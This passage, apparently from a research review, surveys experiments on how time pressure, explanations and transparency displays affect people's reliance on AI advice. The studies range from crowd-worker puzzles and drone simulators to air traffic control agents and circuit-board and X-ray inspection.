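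The prompts may have mattered too. The researchers asked the model to comment on each of the four LSAT options, which resembles Miller's proposal to show evidence for several possibilities. They asked it to defend only its own choice on the visual puzzles. Comments on four options take longer to read, however, and nobody has tested whether they would still help under a time limit.

### Sick aliens and a 60-second timer

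Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) added time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants played doctors who had to use a list of on-screen rules to prescribe one medicine to each of a series of sick aliens.

In one case, the alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Under one rule, brain fog causes low blood pressure. Under another, tranquillisers are the treatment for an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. The AI recommends tranquillisers and gives low blood pressure as the reason. Vitamins are also a correct treatment, but they address fewer of the symptoms, so they earn half a point instead of one.

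The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Its accuracy was 0.70, with each second-best recommendation earning half a point. Some participants had no AI, some saw its advice before they decided, and some saw it only after giving their own answer. A fourth group got a random mixture of these formats.

Under time pressure, one timer counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, and another showed the time left in the session. The 60 seconds were only a recommendation. Participants could continue after the timer reached zero, when it turned red and went into negative numbers.

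The first experiment had 159 participants, who worked through four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. Overreliance on advice that came first did not rise significantly (from 51% to 56%). Participants tended to keep up the pace after the timers disappeared, so the shifts without timers were no longer a fair comparison.

The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 participants a single session of 20 minutes, either with timers or without.

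| Format | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per case, no timer | Seconds per case, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Without timers, the three formats with AI did about equally well on every measure. With timers, the advice-first format became the fastest and had the most overreliance, while accuracy remained similar across the three. Its overreliance rose significantly, from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008), so the share of poor advice that people caught, the quantity in the gain formula, fell from 59% to 41%. That is a smaller drop than the one from 50% to 20% in the invented example, but this timer didn't force anyone to stop.

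Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points, but accuracy fell by only 3, probably because people in a hurry also followed more of the good advice and because second-best medicines still earned half a point. At the average speeds in the table, a participant who saw advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn 22 points, while one who answered first would treat about 22 and earn 17. A clinic with a long queue might reasonably choose the faster format, despite the overreliance. The choice would be harder if the AI were wrong more often or if a wrong medicine could kill.

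The explanation also let participants check only part of the advice. They could confirm that the alien had low blood pressure and that the rule for tranquillisers applied, but to learn whether another medicine was better, they had to work through the other rules. In some cases of overreliance, therefore, participants accepted a valid but second-best medicine, and checking the explanation would not have shown them that a better one existed.

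The recommendation and the explanation always appeared together, so the experiment can't show what the explanation contributed. People might have been just as fast and accurate with the recommendation alone. Swaroop and colleagues leave that question to future work. They also note that their explanations were easy to verify and that other kinds might give different results.

Participants who followed poor advice most often in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. The researchers divided participants into an overrelying half and the rest. On hard cases in the mixed format under time pressure, the overrelying half scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when the advice came first.

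This suggests that a system could learn who needs slowing down, although the analysis was exploratory and nobody has tested such a system in this task. Some of the difference between the two groups also follows from how they were defined, because people who follow wrong advice less often will usually be more accurate. Swaroop and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting people by their behavior in the first half of the session and measuring their accuracy in the second. The less reliant group still mostly did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the overrelying group didn't.

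### Whichever answer comes first

One explanation for the effect of the timer is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express it as a distortion of Bayes' theorem. For a choice between two answers, their model is

odds of an answer = (odds from the case)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

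A rational person has all three exponents equal to 1. An anchored person has β above 1 and so gives the AI's prediction too much weight. Suppose the prior odds are even, a student's record favours "fail" by 3 to 1, and the AI's prediction should count as 2 to 1 for "pass". With β = 1, the combined odds are 3 to 2 for "fail", and the person rejects the prediction. With β = 2, the prediction counts as 4 to 1, so the odds become 4 to 3 for "pass", and the person follows the AI despite having seen the evidence against its prediction.

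Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time reduces anchoring on an AI's prediction. Forty-seven crowd workers predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They saw the AI's prediction without an explanation and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction to create an error that participants could be expected to catch.

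People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time, whatever the limit. More time therefore seems to have helped people reject wrong advice without making them reject other advice more often. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points for each extra second. Participants also had to wait for the time to run out before moving on, whereas an operator with a queue would use any spare seconds for the next case.

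Rastogi and colleagues proved that when time is scarce, the best policy is to give people the maximum time on cases where the AI has low confidence and the minimum on the rest. The proof assumes that extra time makes people more accurate on the low-confidence cases and no more accurate, or even less accurate, on the others. The second assumption is plausible if extra time leads people to reject good advice.

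A second experiment gave people 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 seconds for the others. Overall performance was roughly the same as with other ways of dividing the time. But when people also saw how confident the AI was, this division helped them reject wrong predictions that had low confidence. The confidence label is quick to read, and Rastogi and colleagues call it an explanation, although it gives no reasons.

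Cohen and colleagues calculated how a more drastic policy would have scored on their visual puzzles. The policy accepts the AI's answer whenever the most probable option leads the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. It scored higher than any of the groups, but the researchers applied it to answers that students had already given. It would also fail on the LSAT questions, where the model often gave a high probability to a wrong answer.

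A time limit can also apply to different parts of a decision. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then confirm or change their answer. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, less time before the first answer didn't consistently make people rely more on the AI, but less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. The effects also depended on the task.

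Although this result seems to contradict the alien experiment, where the timer increased overreliance, both fit the idea that people who are short of time keep whichever answer they had first. That answer is the AI's when the advice comes first, and their own when they have already decided. The idea is tentative, because in the alien experiment overreliance also rose a little among people who answered first. If it holds, designers can't assume that a deadline always makes operators rely more on the AI. Asking for the operator's answer first might guard against overreliance on a weak system, but it might also lead a hurried operator to reject good advice from a strong one.

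### The same limit with and without an explanation

In Greinecker's master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations* (2025), 239 participants looked at *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, pictures of crowds in which a small figure may be hidden. An AI suggested whether he was there. Each person had a time limit for half of the decisions. One group saw only the suggestion, a comparison researchers need to learn what an explanation adds under time pressure. The other groups also saw the AI's confidence, a mock-up of a LIME heatmap, or both.

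The time limit made people less accurate and less confident, and they followed the AI more. The heatmaps made responses faster and increased compliance, but didn't increase the number of correct answers. Compliance rose mainly when the AI correctly reported that Waldo was there and when it wrongly reported that he wasn't. Greinecker warns that in medicine, the same kind of error could lead a doctor to accept a scan as clear when the patient has a tumour.

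Fok and Weld's idea of verification offers a possible reason for this pattern. If a heatmap marks Waldo's location, a glance there can confirm the suggestion, but no highlight can prove that he is absent, because that requires searching the whole picture. A heatmap may therefore make people stop searching in the cases where the search matters. However, the heatmaps were mock-ups, so the result concerns how people react to such displays, not how well LIME works.

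Haduong and Smith compared two kinds of pressure on people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. In one condition participants had 30 seconds, and in another they could lose part of a bonus for mistakes. Each participant worked in both conditions and also without pressure. They judged a review, saw the AI's advice, and judged the review again. One group saw no explanation, one saw words highlighted by LIME, and one read a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

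For the text explanation, the researchers told ChatGPT which label to defend and asked for fewer than 50 words on why the review deserved it. The result might sound plausible, but it didn't describe how the advice had come about.

The experiment used two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

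RAIR = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose someone starts out wrong in 30 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer in 12 of them. Their RAIR is 12/30, or 40%. If they start out right in 20 cases where the AI is wrong, and keep their answer in 15, their RSR is 15/20, or 75%. A low RAIR indicates underreliance and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Someone who always follows the AI has an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%.

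Without added pressure, the ChatGPT texts improved both RAIR and RSR. The time limit cancelled this benefit, and readers of the texts had significantly lower RAIR (corrected p = 0.028) and RSR (corrected p = 0.009) with the limit than without it. The threat of losing money also lowered their RSR (corrected p = 0.016). Without pressure, RAIR was lower with LIME than with no explanation. With LIME, both measures fell under the time limit, but when money was at stake, RAIR improved and RSR stayed about the same.

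Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried participants relied more on the AI, and some participants reported doing so. But greater reliance alone would have raised RAIR, because people would have switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right. Since both measures fell, the time limit seems to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad. That is a more serious problem than greater reliance, and a warning such as "trust the system less" wouldn't solve it.

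The effects on accuracy were small, partly because people could hardly do the task. They judged 52% of reviews correctly before seeing the advice and 55% afterwards, compared with 51% and 52% under the time limit. The paper gives identical accuracy figures for all three explanation groups, although it reports a statistically significant difference between them, so the figures can't show which explanation led to better decisions.

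The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer on the advice, but it hardly changed their accuracy. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a higher reward did reduce overreliance. The results may differ because people who try harder can check a path through a maze but still can't tell who wrote a review.

### Crowd workers and mild deadlines

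Crowd workers may not read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), online participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and most of them failed an attention test hidden inside it. They still solved the task about as well as people in an earlier laboratory study. When such an experiment finds no benefit, the explanation may have been useless, or people may have ignored it. The distinction matters less to a hospital whose physicians would also ignore the explanation. But the two groups may have different reasons for skipping it, physicians because a patient is waiting and crowd workers because the next task pays the same.

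The deadlines also differ in how much pressure they create. In the alien experiment, people who saw advice first took 76 seconds when they could choose their own pace, so a 60-second timer put them under pressure. Haduong and Smith report that their participants had plenty of time within the 30-second limit, although many felt anxious about running out, so their result may reflect anxiety more than a shortage of time. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, only 15 of the 47 workers said they frequently used all their time.

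Some time limits are hardly deadlines. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowd workers five minutes to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. In early trials without a limit, people often read the source documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added the limit partly to make participants engage with the AI. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the same experiment and adds that the documents and explanations disappeared when the time ran out.

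Participants named the documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right or whether they had an explanation. Those who had an explanation opened the documents less often. Warren and colleagues see this combination as valuable support for decisions. Under a tighter time limit, it could also become a risk if people read the short explanation and never get to the documents that could show it to be wrong.

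Online experiments are best at comparing displays. They are cheap enough to include hundreds of people, and random assignment means that a difference between two formats probably comes from the formats. A hospital could reasonably conclude that whether advice comes before or after a person's own judgment matters more when people are hurried, and that it should test explanations at the speed staff will use them. It couldn't assume that overreliance would also rise by 18 points among its own staff.

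The main difference between these experiments and expert work is what the participants know. A physician can check an explanation against what she has seen at the bedside. In the alien puzzle, every relevant fact is on the screen, and in the hotel review task, people mostly have to guess. Neither task lets participants check an explanation against their own experience, so these experiments may underestimate the value of explanations to experts.

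In other respects, online experiments may make explanations look better than they would in live work. An alien patient's condition doesn't worsen while the participant reads, and nobody interrupts with a second patient. Timed tasks in simulators can add some of these pressures, usually with far fewer participants. A crowd worker who misses the deadline loses a few cents or sees a timer turn red, whereas an air traffic controller who reads for ten seconds too long may have no safe turn left to choose.

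## Simulator studies: drones, control rooms and air traffic

In a simulator, the aircraft can keep moving while the operator reads. Researchers can also give her other work at the same time, such as routing a second aircraft, and repeat the scenario with a different display. Some simulators are realistic enough to test licensed crews.

Few studies have all these strengths. The longest series of experiments, on drones, has mostly used students who make one decision at a time. The studies with air traffic controllers involve fewer people, and several report only what the controllers said.

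### Three levels of transparency

Most of the drone experiments vary transparency, meaning what the display shows in real time about what the system is doing. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides transparency into three levels that follow Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. The example displays here are invented.

| Level | What the display shows | Example for a drone mission |
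|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goal and current action | "Sending drone 2 to the search area. Priority: speed." |
| 2 | The reasons for the action | "Drone 2 has the shorter route. Rain will slow drone 1." |
| 3 | The expected outcome | "Drone 2 should arrive in 9 minutes with 40% of its fuel left." |

Experiments usually combine the levels, so a highly transparent display contains all three. This makes it hard to tell which level helped. The model also doesn't cover how much of this information an operator can read before she has to act.

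### Choosing between two drones

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, using percentages for the importance of each. Symbols on a map marked conditions, such as rain, that would change these values. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right in 75% of missions.

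The plain display showed only how much importance the Recommender gave to each factor. The detailed display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, with bar charts of its calculations and the conditions it had taken into account.

Suppose travel time counts for 80% of the decision. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 24, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds 8 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. If the Recommender leaves out the rain delay, the detailed display shows a bar of 20 for vehicle 1 with no rain symbol above it, while the map shows rain on that route. A participant who compares the chart with the map can see the mistake.

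With the detailed display, participants accepted right advice more often, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. But they rejected wrong advice no more often, although the chart showed evidence of every error. This evidence may have been harder to use than the errors in the mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues, because participants had to compare two parts of the screen. In 10% of the missions where the advice was right, the chart also contained an error too small to change the answer, so finding an error didn't prove that the advice was wrong.

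This display lowered f in the gain formula, the share of right advice that people reject, but did not change d, the share of wrong advice that they catch. When the system is right 75% of the time and there are two options, a one-point fall in f adds 0.75 points of accuracy, while a one-point rise in d adds 0.25. Raising d can matter more if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, as it may when the advice is to turn an aircraft.

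Other experiments with similar tasks have had mixed results. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also found that participants decided faster and more accurately with a more detailed display, but they were no better overall at rejecting wrong advice. The detailed display did help them reject wrong advice when they knew that the system was less reliable. As in the tests with planted faults, the explanation worked best alongside a warning.

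In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check the automation's advice with a calculator for a small penalty. More transparency made them check less often and didn't make their decisions more accurate. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

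Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found no gain in accuracy from a detailed display either, though it made decisions faster. But when they pooled their group's experiments with the drone task, more transparency improved accuracy on average and reduced decision time and workload. The average benefit seems real for this task, but the evidence comes from one research group, and the effect may be too small to appear in every experiment.

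### Confidence, recommendations and details on demand

In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students also saw a label showing whether the Recommender was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. When the label showed lower confidence, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and they took longer. Overall, the label made no difference to accuracy.

The same paper describes an older study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots' decisions about ice on the aircraft. Updated confidence information made the pilots less likely to follow wrong advice, and a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice. That worked because such advice was right only 25% of the time. If the students had rejected all the "somewhat confident" advice, they would have been right in about 40% of those missions, compared with 60% if they had followed it. A confidence label therefore helps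 a hurried operator only if she knows how accurate advice with that label is, and it helps most when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the recommendation from the information around it. Extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although people seemed to examine the information more closely without one. The researchers had expected extra information to help most when people had no recommendation. People were also faster and more accurate with a recommendation.

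This is a problem for Miller's proposal to show evidence instead of a recommendation, at least for hurried decisions between two options. But Miller had experts in mind, and they may be better at using the evidence.

Tatasciore and colleagues also let people choose the level of detail for each mission, expecting them to read the detailed display more carefully if they had asked for it. The first of their two experiments had 73 undergraduates. Across both experiments, participants chose the detailed display in 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. Offering details on demand can keep a screen clear, but operators may not recognise when they need them.

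### Twelve seconds instead of 25

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether a better display can offset the effects of having less time. Participants again accepted or rejected advice about which vehicle to send, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. Other experiments with this task, including the two described above, used undergraduates, so the results shouldn't be taken as evidence about trained drone crews.

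The shorter limit made participants less accurate and increased their workload. The more transparent display improved accuracy and raised trust and ratings of usability, but it did not change workload or reduce the harm done by the shorter limit. As in the 2024 experiment, accuracy improved more because participants accepted right advice than because they rejected wrong advice.

Suppose, as an invented example, that operators with the plain display are right 80% of the time under a 25-second limit and 72% under a 12-second limit. If the detailed display adds 5 points in both cases, they reach 85% and 77%. For a designer, the detailed display is the better choice under either limit, but the shorter deadline still lowers accuracy by 8 points. The detailed display would offset the time pressure only if it added more points at 12 seconds than at 25.

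In Haduong and Smith's experiment with hotel reviews, a time limit cancelled the benefit of explanations written by ChatGPT. Format may explain the difference from the drone studies, whose displays use symbols and bars that people can scan. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* suggests that graphics also explain why its participants decided faster, whereas people in some earlier studies with text took longer. But the tasks differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of format.

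### Several tasks at once

Operators can also run short of time because they have other work. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) had 30 participants do several drone-control tasks at once. An AI system helped with one task by raising alerts, many of them false. Its basic explanations showed only perceptual information, such as what had triggered an alert. The researchers varied the workload across three levels and told participants to give the AI-assisted task either high or low priority.

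As workload rose, performance on the AI-assisted task fell and people relied more on the AI, especially when the task had low priority. They also verified fewer alerts, even though many were false. Only the task's priority had a statistically significant effect on their use of the explanations. With 30 participants, however, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect of workload, so busy people may still use explanations less.

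Alami and colleagues describe part of the increased reliance as proper offloading, because it freed people for other tasks. That is fair if the other tasks matter more and a false alert does little harm. The same reliance would be a poor strategy for someone who must act on each alert, because many of those actions would be unnecessary. In either case, an explanation can't help an operator who has decided the alert isn't worth her attention.

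A concurrent task seems to have much the same effect as a shorter deadline. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, earlier work with the drone task found that transparency did not offset the harm it did either.

In this kind of work, explanations may be more useful for training operators than for helping them during a shift. Alami's 2024 dissertation, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, reports that training reduced blind reliance on the AI, and that training built on real-time explanations was as effective as traditional guided training. Here too, the evidence comes from controlled experiments, not from operational crews.

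### When explanations slow down the expert

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) studied people working with an unfamiliar AI agent. Each player built a house with the agent in the video game Minecraft. Some players received no explanation, some saw what the agent was doing, and some saw a decision tree showing how it chose its next action. The study's "experts" were skilled at the task but were not professional operators.

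Explanations helped novices, although too much information could burden them. Experts did worse with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues conclude that attending to the explanations hurt experts' performance more than the information helped it.

This account fits the net-gain formula. Suppose reading the tree takes 20 seconds and prevents clashes with the agent that would delay a novice by 40 seconds and an expert by 5. The novice then finishes 20 seconds sooner and the expert 15 seconds later. An expert also builds faster, so she misses more building in the same reading time.

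Attention may not be the whole cause. An expert who learns the agent's rules might also abandon her own good plan to fit them, and so do worse even if reading took no time. Showing experts the decision tree before the game and hiding it during play could separate the two causes. If attention is the problem, most of the harm should disappear.

Despite this result, experts may still need explanations in other tasks. A skilled player already knows how to build the house, and the agent's mistakes do little more than waste her time. A controller who has to decide whether a proposed turn is safe has more to gain from the right information.

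### Nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, the displays made the plant's small automatic devices visible, including interlocks, which block an action when conditions are unsafe. If an interlock is holding a pump off because a tank level is low, a crew that can see the interlock knows this at once, whereas they might otherwise look for a fault in the pump.

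The crews performed better with these displays. In the third experiment, the automation took control of the plant and carried out whole procedures while separate displays showed what it was doing. The benefit did not recur, and Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent.

The automation and its display had both changed, so either or both could have caused the difference. The state of an interlock is a single fact that a crew can use immediately. To use an account of a procedure in progress, the crew must follow the automation's steps as well as the plant, often on another screen. Most AI systems that advise operators are closer to the automation in the third experiment, so the favourable results with interlocks and controllers are less relevant to these systems.

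*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, also reports that operators responded faster to minor and major system upsets when displays were designed for transparency. The 2024 drone paper lists the nuclear research, along with work on ship navigation and automated driving, among several studies with experts that generally support transparency. The nuclear research is the strongest evidence here from professionals because it measured the performance of whole crews, but it only partly supports the principle.

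### Air traffic control: a map of the alternatives

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Their existing tools mostly identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do. The AI agents in the 2026 studies are prototypes, and the researchers worked with simulated traffic.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared two displays for software that proposes how to resolve a conflict. Eleven of the participants were experts with an average of 15 years' operational experience, and most of them now worked as instructors. The other 10 were students at the end of their training.

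The plain display showed the proposed flight paths and the order in which to give instructions. The other display added a "heatmap" (not a saliency map) of the paths the software had explored, both good and bad. It showed, for example, that one aircraft could keep its course or take a less efficient left turn, while two others had to turn left. A controller could therefore see why the software proposed new courses for those two, which the plain display did not show.

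The heatmap reduced workload, as measured by scalp electrodes, and made participants more willing to use the system. Both results held for experts and students. The students thought the AI affected their performance more than the experts thought it affected theirs.

With 21 participants, the study could detect only a large difference between experts and students, so it doesn't contradict Paleja and colleagues. It also measured different outcomes, namely workload, acceptance and intention to use. It didn't test whether controllers resolved conflicts better or noticed a bad proposal. Lower workload could mean that the heatmap made checking easier, or that people checked less. Workload also fell in the drone experiment with 131 students, but they missed as many errors as before.

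Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier research in which controllers valued explanations most when they disagreed with the AI or had to document a decision. When the AI proposed what they expected, an explanation was often unnecessary and could add to their workload. Controllers notice when a proposal surprises them, so disagreement may be a better trigger for an explanation than asking them to judge how difficult the case is. However, disagreement won't trigger an explanation if the controller and the AI have made the same mistake.

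### Grades and comments on two agents

Project Bluebird, which includes the British air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has built two agents that control simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules that came partly from interviews with experts and doesn't plan beyond its next instruction. Falcon searches for efficient plans for all the relevant aircraft together.

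In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), instructors assessed AI agents on exercises from the course for trainee controllers. In each round, an agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises. A separate assessor then gave the final grades.

| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
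| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The grades are judgments, but the instructors were fairly consistent. At least seven of them independently scored each of 19 exercises, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were about as consistent when grading the agents as when grading human trainees.

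Falcon failed on safety although no aircraft in its exercises came too close together. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, for example because the radio fails. Falcon sometimes left aircraft on paths that would have needed another instruction to keep them apart, a fault that an operator would have missed by looking only at the outcomes.

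The instructors' written reports also helped engineers. After the first round, the instructors noted that Hawk made short-term plans without always considering the wider situation. The developers changed its logic so that it identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance, and its planning grade improved. They based this repair on the instructors' observations, not on an explanation method. The assessment didn't compare displays, so the grades measure the agents' competence, not whether an explanation helps a controller.

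Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) did ask about explanations in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Professional controllers commented aloud as they watched the agents Hawk and Falcon work. When an aircraft was selected, the display highlighted the other aircraft that limited the agent's choices. With Falcon, it also drew the planned paths. The paper does not give the number of controllers.

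The highlighting helped the controllers diagnose an error. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the faster aircraft would take five minutes to gain one nautical mile. The controllers judged Hawk too cautious. They could do this quickly because the display showed which aircraft had affected the decision, and they already knew how much a 12-knot difference matters.

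In another case, they couldn't understand why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. The display could show them which aircraft Hawk treated as relevant, but not why it hadn't done what a competent controller would have. Falcon's complete plans gave them more information, but one comment was that "it is a lot to interpret".

Greater transparency didn't always make the controllers trust the agents more. They became increasingly negative about an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early. Lower trust may well have been appropriate given Hawk's and Falcon's grades, and a questionnaire scored with higher trust as success would not have shown this.

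These comments are good evidence about what controllers look for, but Procter and colleagues did not measure whether the displays helped anyone detect errors or decide faster. The controllers were also watching the agents rather than directing traffic, so they were closer to engineers assessing a system than to operators. The displays might be less useful to someone who also had to speak to pilots.

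### A detailed trace for training, a short display for live work

Agent Mallard, another Bluebird prototype, has separate displays for the two kinds of work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes its design for airspace where aircraft follow fixed lanes. Mallard starts with an efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates up to an hour ahead, including cases where the wind changes, a pilot responds late or radio contact fails for 15 minutes.

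If two aircraft come too close in the simulation, Mallard classifies the conflict by their relative height, direction and speed. It then tries standard solutions in a fixed order, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or telling one to descend. After each change, it simulates the whole sector again to check whether the change caused another conflict. If it can't find a safe plan after a limited search, it moves the aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller.

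The software can record every step of this process. The detailed display lets a controller or instructor replay a conflict, see how Mallard classified it, and follow each change to the plan. This record is faithful because it comes directly from the steps that produced the decision.

Even a faithful trace may not show whether an alternative would have been worse. Mallard accepts the first complete plan that passes its safety checks, so if a lane change works, it never simulates a descent. A controller who asks why the aircraft didn't descend can learn only that descent came later in the list. An engineer could simulate the descent afterwards, but the controller would have to work out the answer herself.

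Kent and colleagues intend the detailed trace for training, validation and review because they expect it to burden controllers unnecessarily in routine work. The live display would show the planned paths, the points at which instructions are due, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. Controllers could still call up the reasons for a particular decision. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 articles in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* and drew a similar distinction between developers, who need information about a model's internal operations, and end users, who need information about its results or behaviour.

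The short display also suits the time available. In one example, Mallard predicts a conflict about 13 minutes ahead, whereas a collision-avoidance alert in a real cockpit gives the pilot less than a minute to respond. A controller might have time to inspect one such conflict in detail, but she also has to manage the rest of the sector.

Active controllers and instructors reviewed Mallard's logic in example scenarios and said that it broadly resembled their own reasoning. Early tests on a few simplified exercises suggest that Mallard can resolve conflicts without creating new ones. The researchers have built prototypes of both displays but haven't yet measured their effect on controllers, so it is still unknown whether the displays work as intended. They also leave open how much information the live display should contain, and the value of the design largely depends on this.

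### Paths that controllers can check

Another approach is to build the software around a picture that controllers can already read. A solution-space display marks which actions are safe and which would cause a conflict. In one version, the controller selects an aircraft and sees a map with the unsafe turning points in red. She then decides which of the other points to use.

In *Solution Space Path Planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) turned this idea into an algorithm that searches the same safe regions for an efficient route. The existing display allows only one turning point at a time, which keeps it simple but can produce a poor route when several aircraft are in the way. The algorithm can use several turning points, and it favours straight paths with few turns because these are practical to fly.

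The fastest version took an average of 3.69 milliseconds to find a path in a simulated Dutch sector. At that speed, a controller could try a different turning point and see the result with no noticeable delay. She could test her own alternative, which Mallard's trace might not cover, instead of reading a justification for the software's choice.

Zou and colleagues measured the algorithm's speed but not its benefit to controllers, and they state that they did not evaluate interpretability with users. Earlier studies found that solution-space displays helped controllers, but those displays were simpler. A route with four turns around three moving aircraft is harder to check by eye than a route with one turn, and the algorithm has the most to offer when the route is complex. A useful test would give controllers a mixture of safe and unsafe routes with different numbers of turns, and measure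 how many unsafe routes they catch before the aircraft reaches the first turn.

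## Experiments with professionals on their own tasks

Few experiments have measured how much a professional's experience increases the value of an explanation. The most favourable result comes from a factory.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspect photographs of circuit boards for missing, wrong or faulty components. Each worker judged 200 boards, 28 of them defective, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, saw only the score, while the others also saw a heatmap showing where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

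A second experiment used the same two displays with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. The researchers registered their hypotheses before both experiments.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
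| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected, or the equivalent for X-rays. It rose significantly in both experiments, and the heatmaps didn't slow participants down. Seventy-three percent of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

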